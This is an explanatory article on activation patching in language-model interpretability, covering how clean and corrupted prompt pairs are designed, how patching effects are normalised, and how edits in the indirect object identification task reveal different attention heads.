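# Minimal Contrastive Pairs in Activation Patching: How the Choice of Prompts Shapes the Circuits Found

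## What activation patching measures and why it needs two prompts

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a model on one input, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and inserts them into a run on a different input. If the output changes, the inserted activations carried something that the output depends on. The technique, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Its results depend on the difference between the two inputs, so how the prompts are written matters as much as the patching.

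A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit for "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Rome".

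A language model's layers compute its logits from the input tokens. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each token position has its own vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can copy a name from the start of a sentence to the position of the last word. MLPs process each position separately. An activation is the value that a component takes on a given input.

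For any one task, only some of these components matter much. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

### Three runs on one pair

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with prompts about two landmarks. The clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its answer is "Paris". The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", is equally well formed but has a different answer, "Rome". The two prompts form a contrastive pair, which is also a minimal pair because they differ only in the landmark.

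In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt while the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output. The patched run also uses the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, say the MLP in layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name, with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. All later layers compute from the altered value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark or something the model had derived from it, such as its city. If the output doesn't change, patching that component alone is not enough to restore the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next component, until every head or layer of interest has a score.

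In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the procedure just described denoising. It copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test which of them are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the clean activations that were replaced are necessary to keep it.

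To put a number on either, researchers need a metric, and the usual one is the logit difference: the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the change that a patch causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With each word standing for the logit difference in that run, the denoising effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

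and its mirror image for noising is

(clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

On both scales, 0 means the patch changed nothing. A score of 1 means full restoration on the first scale and full breakdown on the second.

In an invented example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a gap of 5. Patching one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −2 to 1. The denoising effect is (1 − (−2)) / 5 = 0.6, so this activation recovers 60% of the gap. "Paris" is now about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome", whereas before the patch "Rome" was about 7 times as likely as "Paris". If noising the same component lowers the clean run's logit difference only from 3 to 2, the noising effect is (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. The two effects can differ because the surrounding activations are different in each run.

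Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. The denominator also varies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the quality of answers, divides by the original difference alone, so 1.0 means the patch has removed the preference. In the invented example, a noising patch that brought 3 down to 0 would score 1.0 on that scale and 0.6 on the other. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before comparing effects across papers.

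### Why not simply switch a component off?

Ablation, the older and simpler experiment, sets a component's activation to zero and checks how the model's output changes. It needs only one prompt. But an activation on "The Colosseum is in" holds many kinds of information, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all of this together, so if the answer gets worse, the researcher cannot tell which loss caused it.

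A second prompt lets the researcher choose what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda show this by keeping a prompt about the Colosseum and varying the prompt it is paired with. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, so it helps locate where the model represents the prompt's language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark. A pair that ends in "the city of" and "the country of" keeps the landmark fixed and isolates the part of the model that determines which of the landmark's attributes to recall. Each pair can pick out different components of the same model.

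Zero is also an odd value to insert. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. An activation from another ordinary prompt is a value the model does produce, although it can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the run. Dataset averages and random noise can also be used as substitutes, but they have their own problems.

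Because patching isolates the effect of the difference between two prompts, it misses whatever they have in common. Both landmark prompts call for a city, so patching between them will not find the components that determine that a city should come next. Those components behave alike in both runs, so swapping their activations changes almost nothing. A low score means that a component had little to do with the difference in the model's answers, but the component may still have been important for producing each answer.

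### Indirect object identification

Most of the careful comparisons of prompt pairs use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The standard labels are IO for the indirect object (Mary), S for the subject (John), and S1 and S2 for the subject's first and second mentions.

Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between IO and S, and it ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads and roughly follows this procedure. Duplicate token heads act at S2 and signal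 that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where they keep the name mover heads from attending to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. This need not contradict the older figure, which is only how often the model ranks IO above S.

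In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda denoised the residual stream on one IOI pair, one layer and one position at a time. The corrupted prompt replaces S2 with IO, so that Mary does the giving and the answer becomes "John". In the early layers, only the patch at S2 restored "Mary", because the prompts differ only there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token without passing through the words in between. This sweep locates the information about who the second subject is, but doesn't show what the model computes from it. It also can't show how the model recognises that a name is due, because both prompts require one.

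### From many pairs to a circuit

One pair is weak evidence for a circuit, because accidents of wording can affect the result. For example, "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", in a task where the total logit difference is about 3. This bias cancels if the researcher also runs the pair with the clean and corrupted prompts exchanged and averages the two results. Averaging out other accidents of wording takes more pairs, so researchers usually generate many from templates, compute each component's effect on each pair, and take the mean. If each effect is divided by its pair's clean-corrupted gap, a patch that moves the logit difference by 1 gets an effect of 2 on a pair whose gap is only 0.5, and a few such pairs can dominate the mean. Dividing the average change by the average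 gap avoids this.

The averages then need a cut-off. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. Others rank the components and keep the top k. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) looks for the smallest top-k set that preserves at least 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer while all other components stay frozen. The circuit is therefore the set of components whose average effects on particular prompts pass the cut-off, and changing the prompts or the cut-off can change which components are included.

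All this is expensive, because every patch needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the change in the metric for a tiny change in that activation. Multiply it by the change that the patch would make, and the result approximates the effect of the patch:

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run.

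Activations are vectors, so the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. This is the denoising version, before division by the gap. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the subtraction. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so activation patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

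The estimate assumes that the metric responds linearly to changes in activations. Nanda reports that this works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, a method now known as edge attribution patching (EAP). It averages each edge's score over the pairs, sorts the edges by score and keeps the top k. On a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates matched the real patching effects poorly (R² of 0.27) and were about twice as large. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an algorithm that relies on real patches, at recovering the circuits earlier researchers had found. Syed and colleagues concede that those reference circuits are imperfect. It makes sense to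 use EAP as a filter and then test the remaining edges with real patching. A later version, EAP-IG, integrates gradients instead of relying on a single one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says it was meant to make the circuits more faithful to the full model.

### Where the method came from

Linguists have long compared sentences that differ in one element, and researchers adopted this method for language models. For instance, they check whether a model scores "is" above "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Such tests show whether a model gets agreement right, but not which components are responsible.

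Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics, to language models. The method separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, and it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the illness. Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effects that pass through neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". After "The man said that", it assigned 31.5% to "he" and 2.4% to "she". They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a single component to the value it takes under "man". This procedure is now called activation patching, and the logarithm of their he-to-she ratio is now called the logit difference. On one set of test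 sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The two prompts are not quite a minimal pair, because replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and also removes the occupation.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used a cleaner contrast, changing only the number of the subject, "author" to "authors", in 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. Its neuron-level results suggested that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

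Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same kind of swap to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this "interchange intervention" with a network that adds three numbers. If some location stores the sum of the first two, then running the network on 1, 2, 3 with that location's value taken from a run on 4, 5, 6 must give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output refutes the hypothesis that the location stores that sum. Patching for localisation measures only how much the output changes.

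Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a whole circuit using path patching, a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method that patches only chosen connections between components. Their corrupted prompts for IOI contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and no single answer was right. Nanda's corrupted prompt for the same task keeps a repeated name and reverses the answer.

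## Choosing the one factor that a pair should isolate

Before writing any prompts, a researcher has to decide what the two prompts should differ in. It helps to write the task down as a small causal model, which lists the properties of the input that matter and gives a rule that turns them into the correct answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains patching with subject-verb agreement. The clean prompt is "The manager", the corrupted prompt is "The managers", and the answers to compare are "is" and "are". The causal model has a single arrow:

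number of the subject → form of the verb

The subject's number is the target factor, the property whose processing the pair should isolate. The choice of noun, the tense and any words between subject and verb are nuisance factors. They don't affect which verb form is correct, but they can shift the language model's scores, so the researcher has to make sure they don't differ between the two prompts by accident.

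Other tasks have intermediate steps. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) represent two-digit addition as a causal model with a variable for the carried one. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the carry is replaced with its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the causal model outputs 32. Patching a component that holds the carry should therefore also produce 32. One of their pairs compares 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. The tens digits are the same in both sums, and both answers end in 2, but the first answer is 92 and the second is 82 because only the first sum carries a one. The ones digits have to differ because the carry depends on them, but the pair keeps most of what they affect the same.

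Even a perfectly designed pair may target a factor that the language model does not use, because the model may solve the task in some other way. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry variable, their results were at chance for Gemma-2 2B and only slightly better for Llama-3.1 8B, and they acknowledge that these models may contain no such variable.

The corrupted prompt also determines which task the experiment studies. Mueller and colleagues point out that if it replaces one of the names in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one kind of corrupted prompt that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and another that swaps its content, because identifying the right option and finding its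 letter might happen in different places in the model.

### When a pair is valid

A pair isolates its target factor if it meets four conditions:

- The target factor has a different value in each prompt.
- Every nuisance factor has the same value in both.
- The correct answer changes as the causal model predicts.
- Both prompts are ordinary inputs, of a kind the model normally handles.

The pair "The manager" and "The managers" meets these conditions, but "The manager" and "The directors" does not, because the noun itself changes as well as its number. "The sheep" would be a poor corrupted prompt because it could be singular or plural, so the causal model doesn't predict a particular verb form. These conditions concern only the correct answers, and a separate check is needed to see whether the language model gives them.

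The clean and corrupted prompts need different answers, and it is easy to break this condition without noticing. *MIB* includes a multiple-choice question about the colour of salmon meat, which the prompt gives as pink. The options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. Changing "pink" to "yellow" in both the prompt's statement and the options changes the correct colour, but the correct letter is still D. A researcher who compares the scores of letters will then find almost no gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so calculating the normalised patching effect means dividing by a number close to zero. Moving "pink" to option C instead changes the correct letter.

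Researchers can sometimes change two factors at once and still tell them apart, if each predicts a different output. Suppose the answer to the original question is D, and the other prompt labels its options E, Z, F and L and puts "pink" third, so that its answer is F. Mueller and colleagues insert activations from such a prompt into the run on the original question. If the patched component holds the position of the right option, the output should be C, the third letter in the original question. If it holds the answer letter itself, the output should be F. If it holds neither, the output should stay at D. This would not work with only two possible answers, so the nuisance factors would have to stay fixed.

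### Why unchanged components score zero

Suppose that a component has the activation *a* in the clean run and the same activation *a* in the corrupted run. A denoising patch removes *a* from the corrupted run and puts *a* back. Every later layer then computes what it computed before, so the patched logit difference equals the corrupted one, and the patching effect is

(corrupted − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 0.

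The same argument applies to noising, with the two runs swapped, and to attribution patching, because the difference between the two activations is zero. A component whose activation is the same in both runs therefore scores exactly 0, even if the model cannot produce either answer without it.

The proof applies to a component patched alone. If the researcher patches several components together, the other patches may give this component a value it had in neither original run, and resetting it to *a* can then change the output.

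In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. The two prompts have the same tokens before the first changed token, so every layer computes the same activations at those positions in both prompts. Patching these activations changes nothing, so every component there must score zero. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches models that read images as well as text, leaves these positions out when its two prompts differ in one word. In IOI, if only S2 changes, the result leaves out everything the model computes at the earlier "John" and "Mary", including anything that later heads read from there.

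At positions after the changed token, whether a component has the same activation in both runs depends on what it does. Heimersheim and Nanda give the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of", completed by "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", completed by "America". Neither politician still holds office, but the pair works as long as the model gives these answers. Components that encode "the answer is a country" or "this is a political leader" have the same activation in both runs, so patching does not detect them, as with the components that call for a city in the landmark prompts. If a single component encodes both the person and the fact that a country comes next, patching changes only the information about the person, so the component appears in the result only because of that information.

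Pairing "Angela Merkel was born in the city of" with "Angela Merkel was born in the country of" would bring out the country components, but it would have the opposite blind spot. All the processing at the name's position would score zero because the name comes before the changed word.

A patching effect of zero can also have causes other than equal activations. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) takes an effect near zero to show that the component is "not on a causal path between the corrupted input and the output difference". This rightly limits the claim to the difference between two inputs, but it is still too strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reasons why a patch can fail even though the component matters: the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, several redundant circuits may exist,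 or the behaviour may be spread over many directions in the activations. Mueller similarly notes that when two components are each sufficient for an answer, removing either one changes nothing, so a search that removes one at a time misses both.

Mueller also gives a case in which the missing components were found later. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, contained an attention feature that promotes the next item, but did not show where this feature got its input. When he used the feature's own activation as the metric instead of the logit difference, he found a chain that runs from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The original search had missed them because it kept only components that measurably affected the final answer.

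### What each IOI edit changes

Heimersheim and Nanda list eight corrupted versions of the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and label each with the property it traces. Some of the labels are imprecise, so it is safer to work out the changes from the sentences themselves. Three properties matter: name value (which name is the subject and which is the indirect object), name order (whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening sentence), and duplication (whether any name repeats). In the clean version, John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the repeated name comes first.

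| Corrupted version | Name value | Name order | Duplication | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | indirect object becomes Alice | same | same | Alice |
| Alice and Mary … Alice | subject becomes Alice | same | same | Mary |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | both change | same | same | Bob |
| John and Mary … Mary | subject and indirect object trade names | repeated name now second | same | John |
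| Mary and John … Mary | subject and indirect object trade names | same | same | John |
| John and Mary … Alice | new giver, Alice | undefined | lost | none |
| Alice and Mary … John | Alice replaces the first John | undefined | lost | none |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all names change | undefined | lost | none |
| Mary and John … John (added from *MIB*) | same | repeated name now second | same | Mary |

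The first three versions change only the name values, as labelled, but they don't all suit the same metric. Replacing John with Alice doesn't change the correct answer, which is still "Mary". Replacing Mary with Alice changes the answer to a name that isn't in the clean prompt. A component that favours any name in the text would then help "Mary" in one run and "Alice" in the other, so it would score well without identifying the indirect object.

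Changing "John and Mary … John" to "John and Mary … Mary" replaces one token but changes two properties. The indirect object changes from Mary to John, and the repeated name is now the second of the two names introduced instead of the first. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this edit as changing which name is the direct object and which is the indirect object, but "direct object" should read "subject", because the direct object is the bottle of milk in both sentences.

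The label for "Mary and John … Mary" is further off. It describes a change in the position of the names that keeps the same subject and indirect object. The edit instead swaps the roles, making Mary the giver and John the receiver, and keeps the order, since the repeated name still comes first. The table assigns this edit the correct property, the value of the indirect object but not its position. The edit that fits the label is "Mary and John … John", which is missing from the table but is one of Mueller and colleagues' own eight IOI edits. The two lists give the same answers for the kinds of edit they share.

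The two edits that break the repetition cannot change duplication alone. They also introduce a new name and remove any information about whether the repeated name comes first or second. Both remaining names are then equally good answers, which is why *MIB* lists no correct completion for the version with a new giver. Heimersheim and Nanda's last edit, which uses three new names, cannot find "all relevant components" as it is supposed to, because components that signal that a name is due have the same activations in both runs.

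An edit that changes more tokens can change fewer factors. Changing "John and Mary … John" to "Mary and John … Mary" alters all three name tokens but isolates name value. Both names appear in both prompts, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should reverse. Changing only the final name token, to get "John and Mary … Mary", changes both name value and order.

Mixing the subject's position with its name matters because GPT-2 small seems to process them separately. Mueller and colleagues took the four S-inhibition heads from the original IOI circuit and asked which carried the subject's position and which its name. Of all the ways to divide up whole heads, the best match assigned position to heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 and head 6 in layer 8, and the name to head 10 in layer 8. The division is imperfect, since selecting directions inside the heads matched the causal model better than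 using whole heads. Still, an experiment that used only the one-token edit would have found all four heads but would not have shown that they carry different information.

"Mary and John … John" isolates order but leaves the answer unchanged, so the ordinary clean-corrupted gap is close to zero. A researcher can still use this version by inserting its position heads' activations into the clean run. Those activations carry the wrong position while the rest of the run is as before, so the preference for "Mary" should fall. Because the ordinary gap is near zero, that drop has to be reported in logits or relative to the clean run's logit difference.

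### Holding a nuisance factor constant or balancing it

An invented example shows how a second factor that changes along with the first distorts the result. Let *f* be the number of the subject and *g* the number of a noun that stands between subject and verb, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. In "The key to the cabinets", *f* is +1 and *g* is −1. Only *f* determines the correct verb, but the model also leans a little towards the nearer noun, so that its logit difference between "is" and "are" is

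3*f* + *g*.

Component A carries *f*, the number of the subject, and component B carries *g*, the number of the second noun. The researcher pairs "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinets", which changes both factors. The clean logit difference is 3 + 1 = 4 and the corrupted one is −3 − 1 = −4, so the gap between them is 8. Denoising A raises the corrupted value from −4 to 2, which is 6/8 or 75% of the gap. Denoising B raises it from −4 to −2, which is 2/8 or 25%. With a cut-off of 10%, B is included in the circuit for subject number although it carries no information about the subject.

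Holding *g* constant removes the problem. If the corrupted prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", B has the same activation in both runs, so it scores zero. The gap shrinks to 4 − (−2) = 6, and A accounts for all of it.

The researcher can instead balance the pairs by keeping the first, in which *g* goes from singular to plural, and adding a second in which it goes from plural to singular, "The key to the cabinets" against "The keys to the cabinet". The logit differences in the second pair are 2 and −2, a gap of 4. Denoising B in this pair lowers the corrupted logit difference from −2 to −4. B's raw effects in the two pairs are therefore +2 and −2, which average to zero.

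This works only if the researcher averages before normalising. Averaging the raw effects and then dividing by the mean gap of 6 gives the correct values, 1 for A and 0 for B. Dividing each effect by its own pair's gap before averaging gives B 2/8 = 0.25 in the first pair and −2/4 = −0.5 in the second. The mean is −0.125, so B would appear to work against the right answer. A would get 6/8 and 6/4, a mean of 1.125, which is more than the whole effect.

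| Design | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| *f* and *g* change together | 75% | 25% |
| *g* held constant | 100% | 0% |
| *g* balanced, average first | 100% | 0% |
| *g* balanced, normalise first | 112.5% | −12.5% |

The cancellation holds even if the formula is nonlinear. The subject is plural in both corrupted runs, so patching B moves the logit difference between the same two values, up in one pair and down in the other. The cancellation does require that the two groups of pairs match in everything else and that the effects keep their signs when averaged. Averaging absolute values instead gives B a mean effect of 2, a third of the mean gap.

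Holding a factor constant is cleaner where the language permits it, because the factor's effect is then exactly zero in every pair. But the result covers only one value of the factor. If component A had an effect only when the nearby noun was singular, a researcher whose pairs always used "cabinet" would not discover that restriction. Balanced pairs cover both cases. They also let the researcher see the nuisance factor's influence, because B's effects average zero but vary between +2 and −2. Balancing is also the only option when the factor has to change, as when one of two names is more common than the other.

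Mueller and colleagues also balance their data so that the factor under study should change the answer in only half of the tests. Their prompts ask for the country, continent or language of a city, as in "Paris is on the continent of". A patch that brings in another city's country should change the answer when the prompt asks for the country, but not when it asks for the continent. If every test asked for the country, replacing the city's entire activation could appear to isolate that attribute perfectly. In the balanced data for Gemma-2, replacing the entire activation gave the expected output in only 45% to 49% of cases, averaged over layers. A method trained to pick out the relevant directions within the activation reached 57% to 75%.

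### Can one factor change alone in natural language?

In a formula, *f* can change while *g* stays fixed, but replacing a word often changes several properties at once. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" changes the country, but also the person's gender, native language and frequency in the training text. Pairing Biden with Emmanuel Macron instead would hold gender constant but leave the other differences. In *MIB*, one edit to the salmon question replaces the fish with a banana, so the prompt describes a banana as pink. The correct letter is still D, but the statement is now implausible, so the edit will also affect a component that responds to conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas.

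Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit is a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes other changes along with the intended one. A researcher can change a patient's gender by replacing "male" with "female" or by swapping the pronouns, and the two edits may not affect a model equally. The effect of gender therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies the wording.

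In their experiment on 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and almost as often (14.1%) when they paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning. They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment decisions, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method can still detect real effects, as it found a clear gender bias in the expected direction when the task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

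These measurements are of outputs and do not carry over to patching unchanged. The flip rate has no direction, so the disturbance from a paraphrase looks the same as a real effect of gender. Patching with a signed logit difference is less prone to this problem. If rewording raises the score on some pairs and lowers it on others, its effect cancels in the mean, as *g* did, whereas the target factor moves the score in the same direction every time. Pairs with a predicted reversal of the answer are therefore better evidence than pairs where the answer merely changes.

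Averaging over more pairs does not help when another property always accompanies the target factor. "Managers" differs from "manager" in number, but it also ends in "s", so a component that only detects the final "s" will score well on every regular noun in the dataset. The researcher has to separate the two properties, for example by including irregular plurals such as "child" and "children" or "woman" and "women". A component that responds to number should also respond to the change in these pairs, while one that detects the final "s" should not.

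*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024), which studies how wording affects readers, offers a definition that also fits patching. It divides a text into the part under study and all the remaining language, and defines the isolated effect of the part under study as its average effect over all possible variations of the rest. If the researcher models the remaining language badly, the estimate is biased. A set of templates covers only a small fraction of the possible variations, so a patching experiment estimates an average over the sentences the researcher chose to write. If those are short sentences with regular nouns, the pairs can support the claim that certain heads respond to the subject's number in sentences of that kind.

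Researchers can also apply the comparison with paraphrases directly to patching. In addition to the pairs that change the target factor, they patch between pairs that reword the prompt to a similar extent but keep the factor fixed. Both prompts in a rewording pair have the same correct answer, so the effects have to stay in raw logits. A head that moves the logit difference as much for a rewording as for a change of number is probably reacting to the wording. Paraphrases bring their own changes in frequency and style, so the comparison is imperfect, but it estimates how much of a component's score any edit of that size would have produced.

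## Choosing which tokens to change, and how to change them

An IOI sentence contains three name tokens, and a researcher can corrupt it by changing one, two or all of them. Each choice alters different information, so patching identifies different heads. The method of corruption also matters, because a real name and random noise in the same position affect later layers differently.

### Which tokens to change

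Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting IOI sentences such as "John and Mary … John" in GPT-2 small. The first replaces S2 with the other name, giving "John and Mary … Mary". The second replaces S1 and IO with random names and keeps S2, as in "Alice and Bob … John". In both experiments, they denoised one head at a time and applied their cut-off of two standard deviations.

The table shows which heads they detected with the logit difference. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. The table also includes induction heads, which act at S2 and help signal that the name has occurred before, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

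| Group of heads | S2 replaced | S1 and IO replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 9.9 | all three |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Duplicate token heads (two) | none | none |
| Induction heads (two) | 5.5 | none |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | both | both |

Zhang and Nanda also repeated each experiment with noise instead of replacement names, and with two other metrics. Changing S1 and IO revealed all three name movers in five of the six combinations of corruption method and metric. With replacement names and probability as the metric, it revealed only head 9.9. Changing S2 never revealed heads 9.6 or 10.0.

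The results differ because the edits leave different information in the corrupted prompt. If only S2 changes, "John" and "Mary" are both still available to copy, and the prompts differ in which name is repeated. An S-inhibition head's clean activation carries the information that John is the repeated name, so patching it into the corrupted run can shift several name movers towards "Mary" at once. Patching a single name mover restores only that head's contribution, which is probably why the effects of two of the three name movers fall below a cut-off that depends on the spread of all the effects.

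If S1 and IO change, "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from the first name, but they then copy "Bob", so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" barely changes. By contrast, the clean output of a name mover already contains "Mary", so patching it directly raises the logit for "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda's explanation for the result is that this edit changes the values of S1 and IO while keeping their positions fixed. But the edit also breaks the repetition, since "John" now occurs only once. The S-inhibition heads should therefore have different activations in the two runs, so unchanged activations can't explain their low scores. They go undetected because the name they would help to select is missing. A researcher who sees a low score should consider both possibilities, that the component's activation didn't change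 and that the name it would help to select is missing.

The broadest edit replaces all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol". Wang and colleagues used it to find their whole circuit, but they patched one kind of connection at a time and worked backwards from the output. They first patched the connections from each head to the logits and found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then patched the connections into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Finally, they patched the connections into the S-inhibition heads' values, which carry the information those heads pass on, and found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads.

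An edit this broad shows that a head matters but not what information it carries, so Wang and colleagues used narrower edits to find out. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first occurred and hardly anything about which name it is, so an experiment that changed only the names would have missed them.

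Letter counting offers a similar choice. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and corrupted them in three ways:

| Edit | Corrupted prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | The number of a's in apple is | 1 |
| Word | The number of a's in ada is | 2 |
| Letter | The number of p's in apple is | 2 |
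| Both | The number of p's in ada is | 0 |

In all of Datta and colleagues' templates, the letter comes before the word, so patching at the letter has no effect when only the word changes. Changing the letter can also reveal heads that read it while the model is processing the word. Changing both covers more of the computation, but it no longer separates the two sources of information, and it can leave the answer unchanged. For instance, the count is one for both "p" in "pad" and "a" in "apple". Datta and colleagues filter out pairs with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which should remove most pairs that share an answer.

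None of the three edits revealed a clear circuit. In Qwen2.5-3B, information moved from the letter and the word to later tokens in the middle and late layers, but no attention head specialised in carrying it. Restoration was mostly below 5% and scattered over many layers. One late head, head 4 in layer 32, had a negative effect of about 10% to 15%. Datta and colleagues conclude that the information is split over many heads. That is plausible, but the models they tested count only about as accurately as random guessing, so there may be no working circuit to find.

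Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of token whenever the task allows. It's best to keep the results of each edit separate, because the differences between them can suggest what a head does. In IOI, a head that appears only when S2 changes probably helps select a name, while one that also appears when S1 and IO change probably writes the name to the output.

### Real tokens or random noise

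Researchers commonly corrupt the chosen tokens in one of two ways. Token replacement swaps them for similar tokens, so the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text. Gaussian noise corruption keeps the text and adds random numbers to their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the first layer.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the noise method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), as part of a procedure they called causal tracing. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added noise to the embedding of every token in the subject ("The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they used ten random draws per prompt. Across 1,000 facts, the average probability of the right answer fell from about 27% to 8.5%. They then restored clean activations one position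 and layer at a time.

Restoring activations had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the answer appears there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs there raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject.

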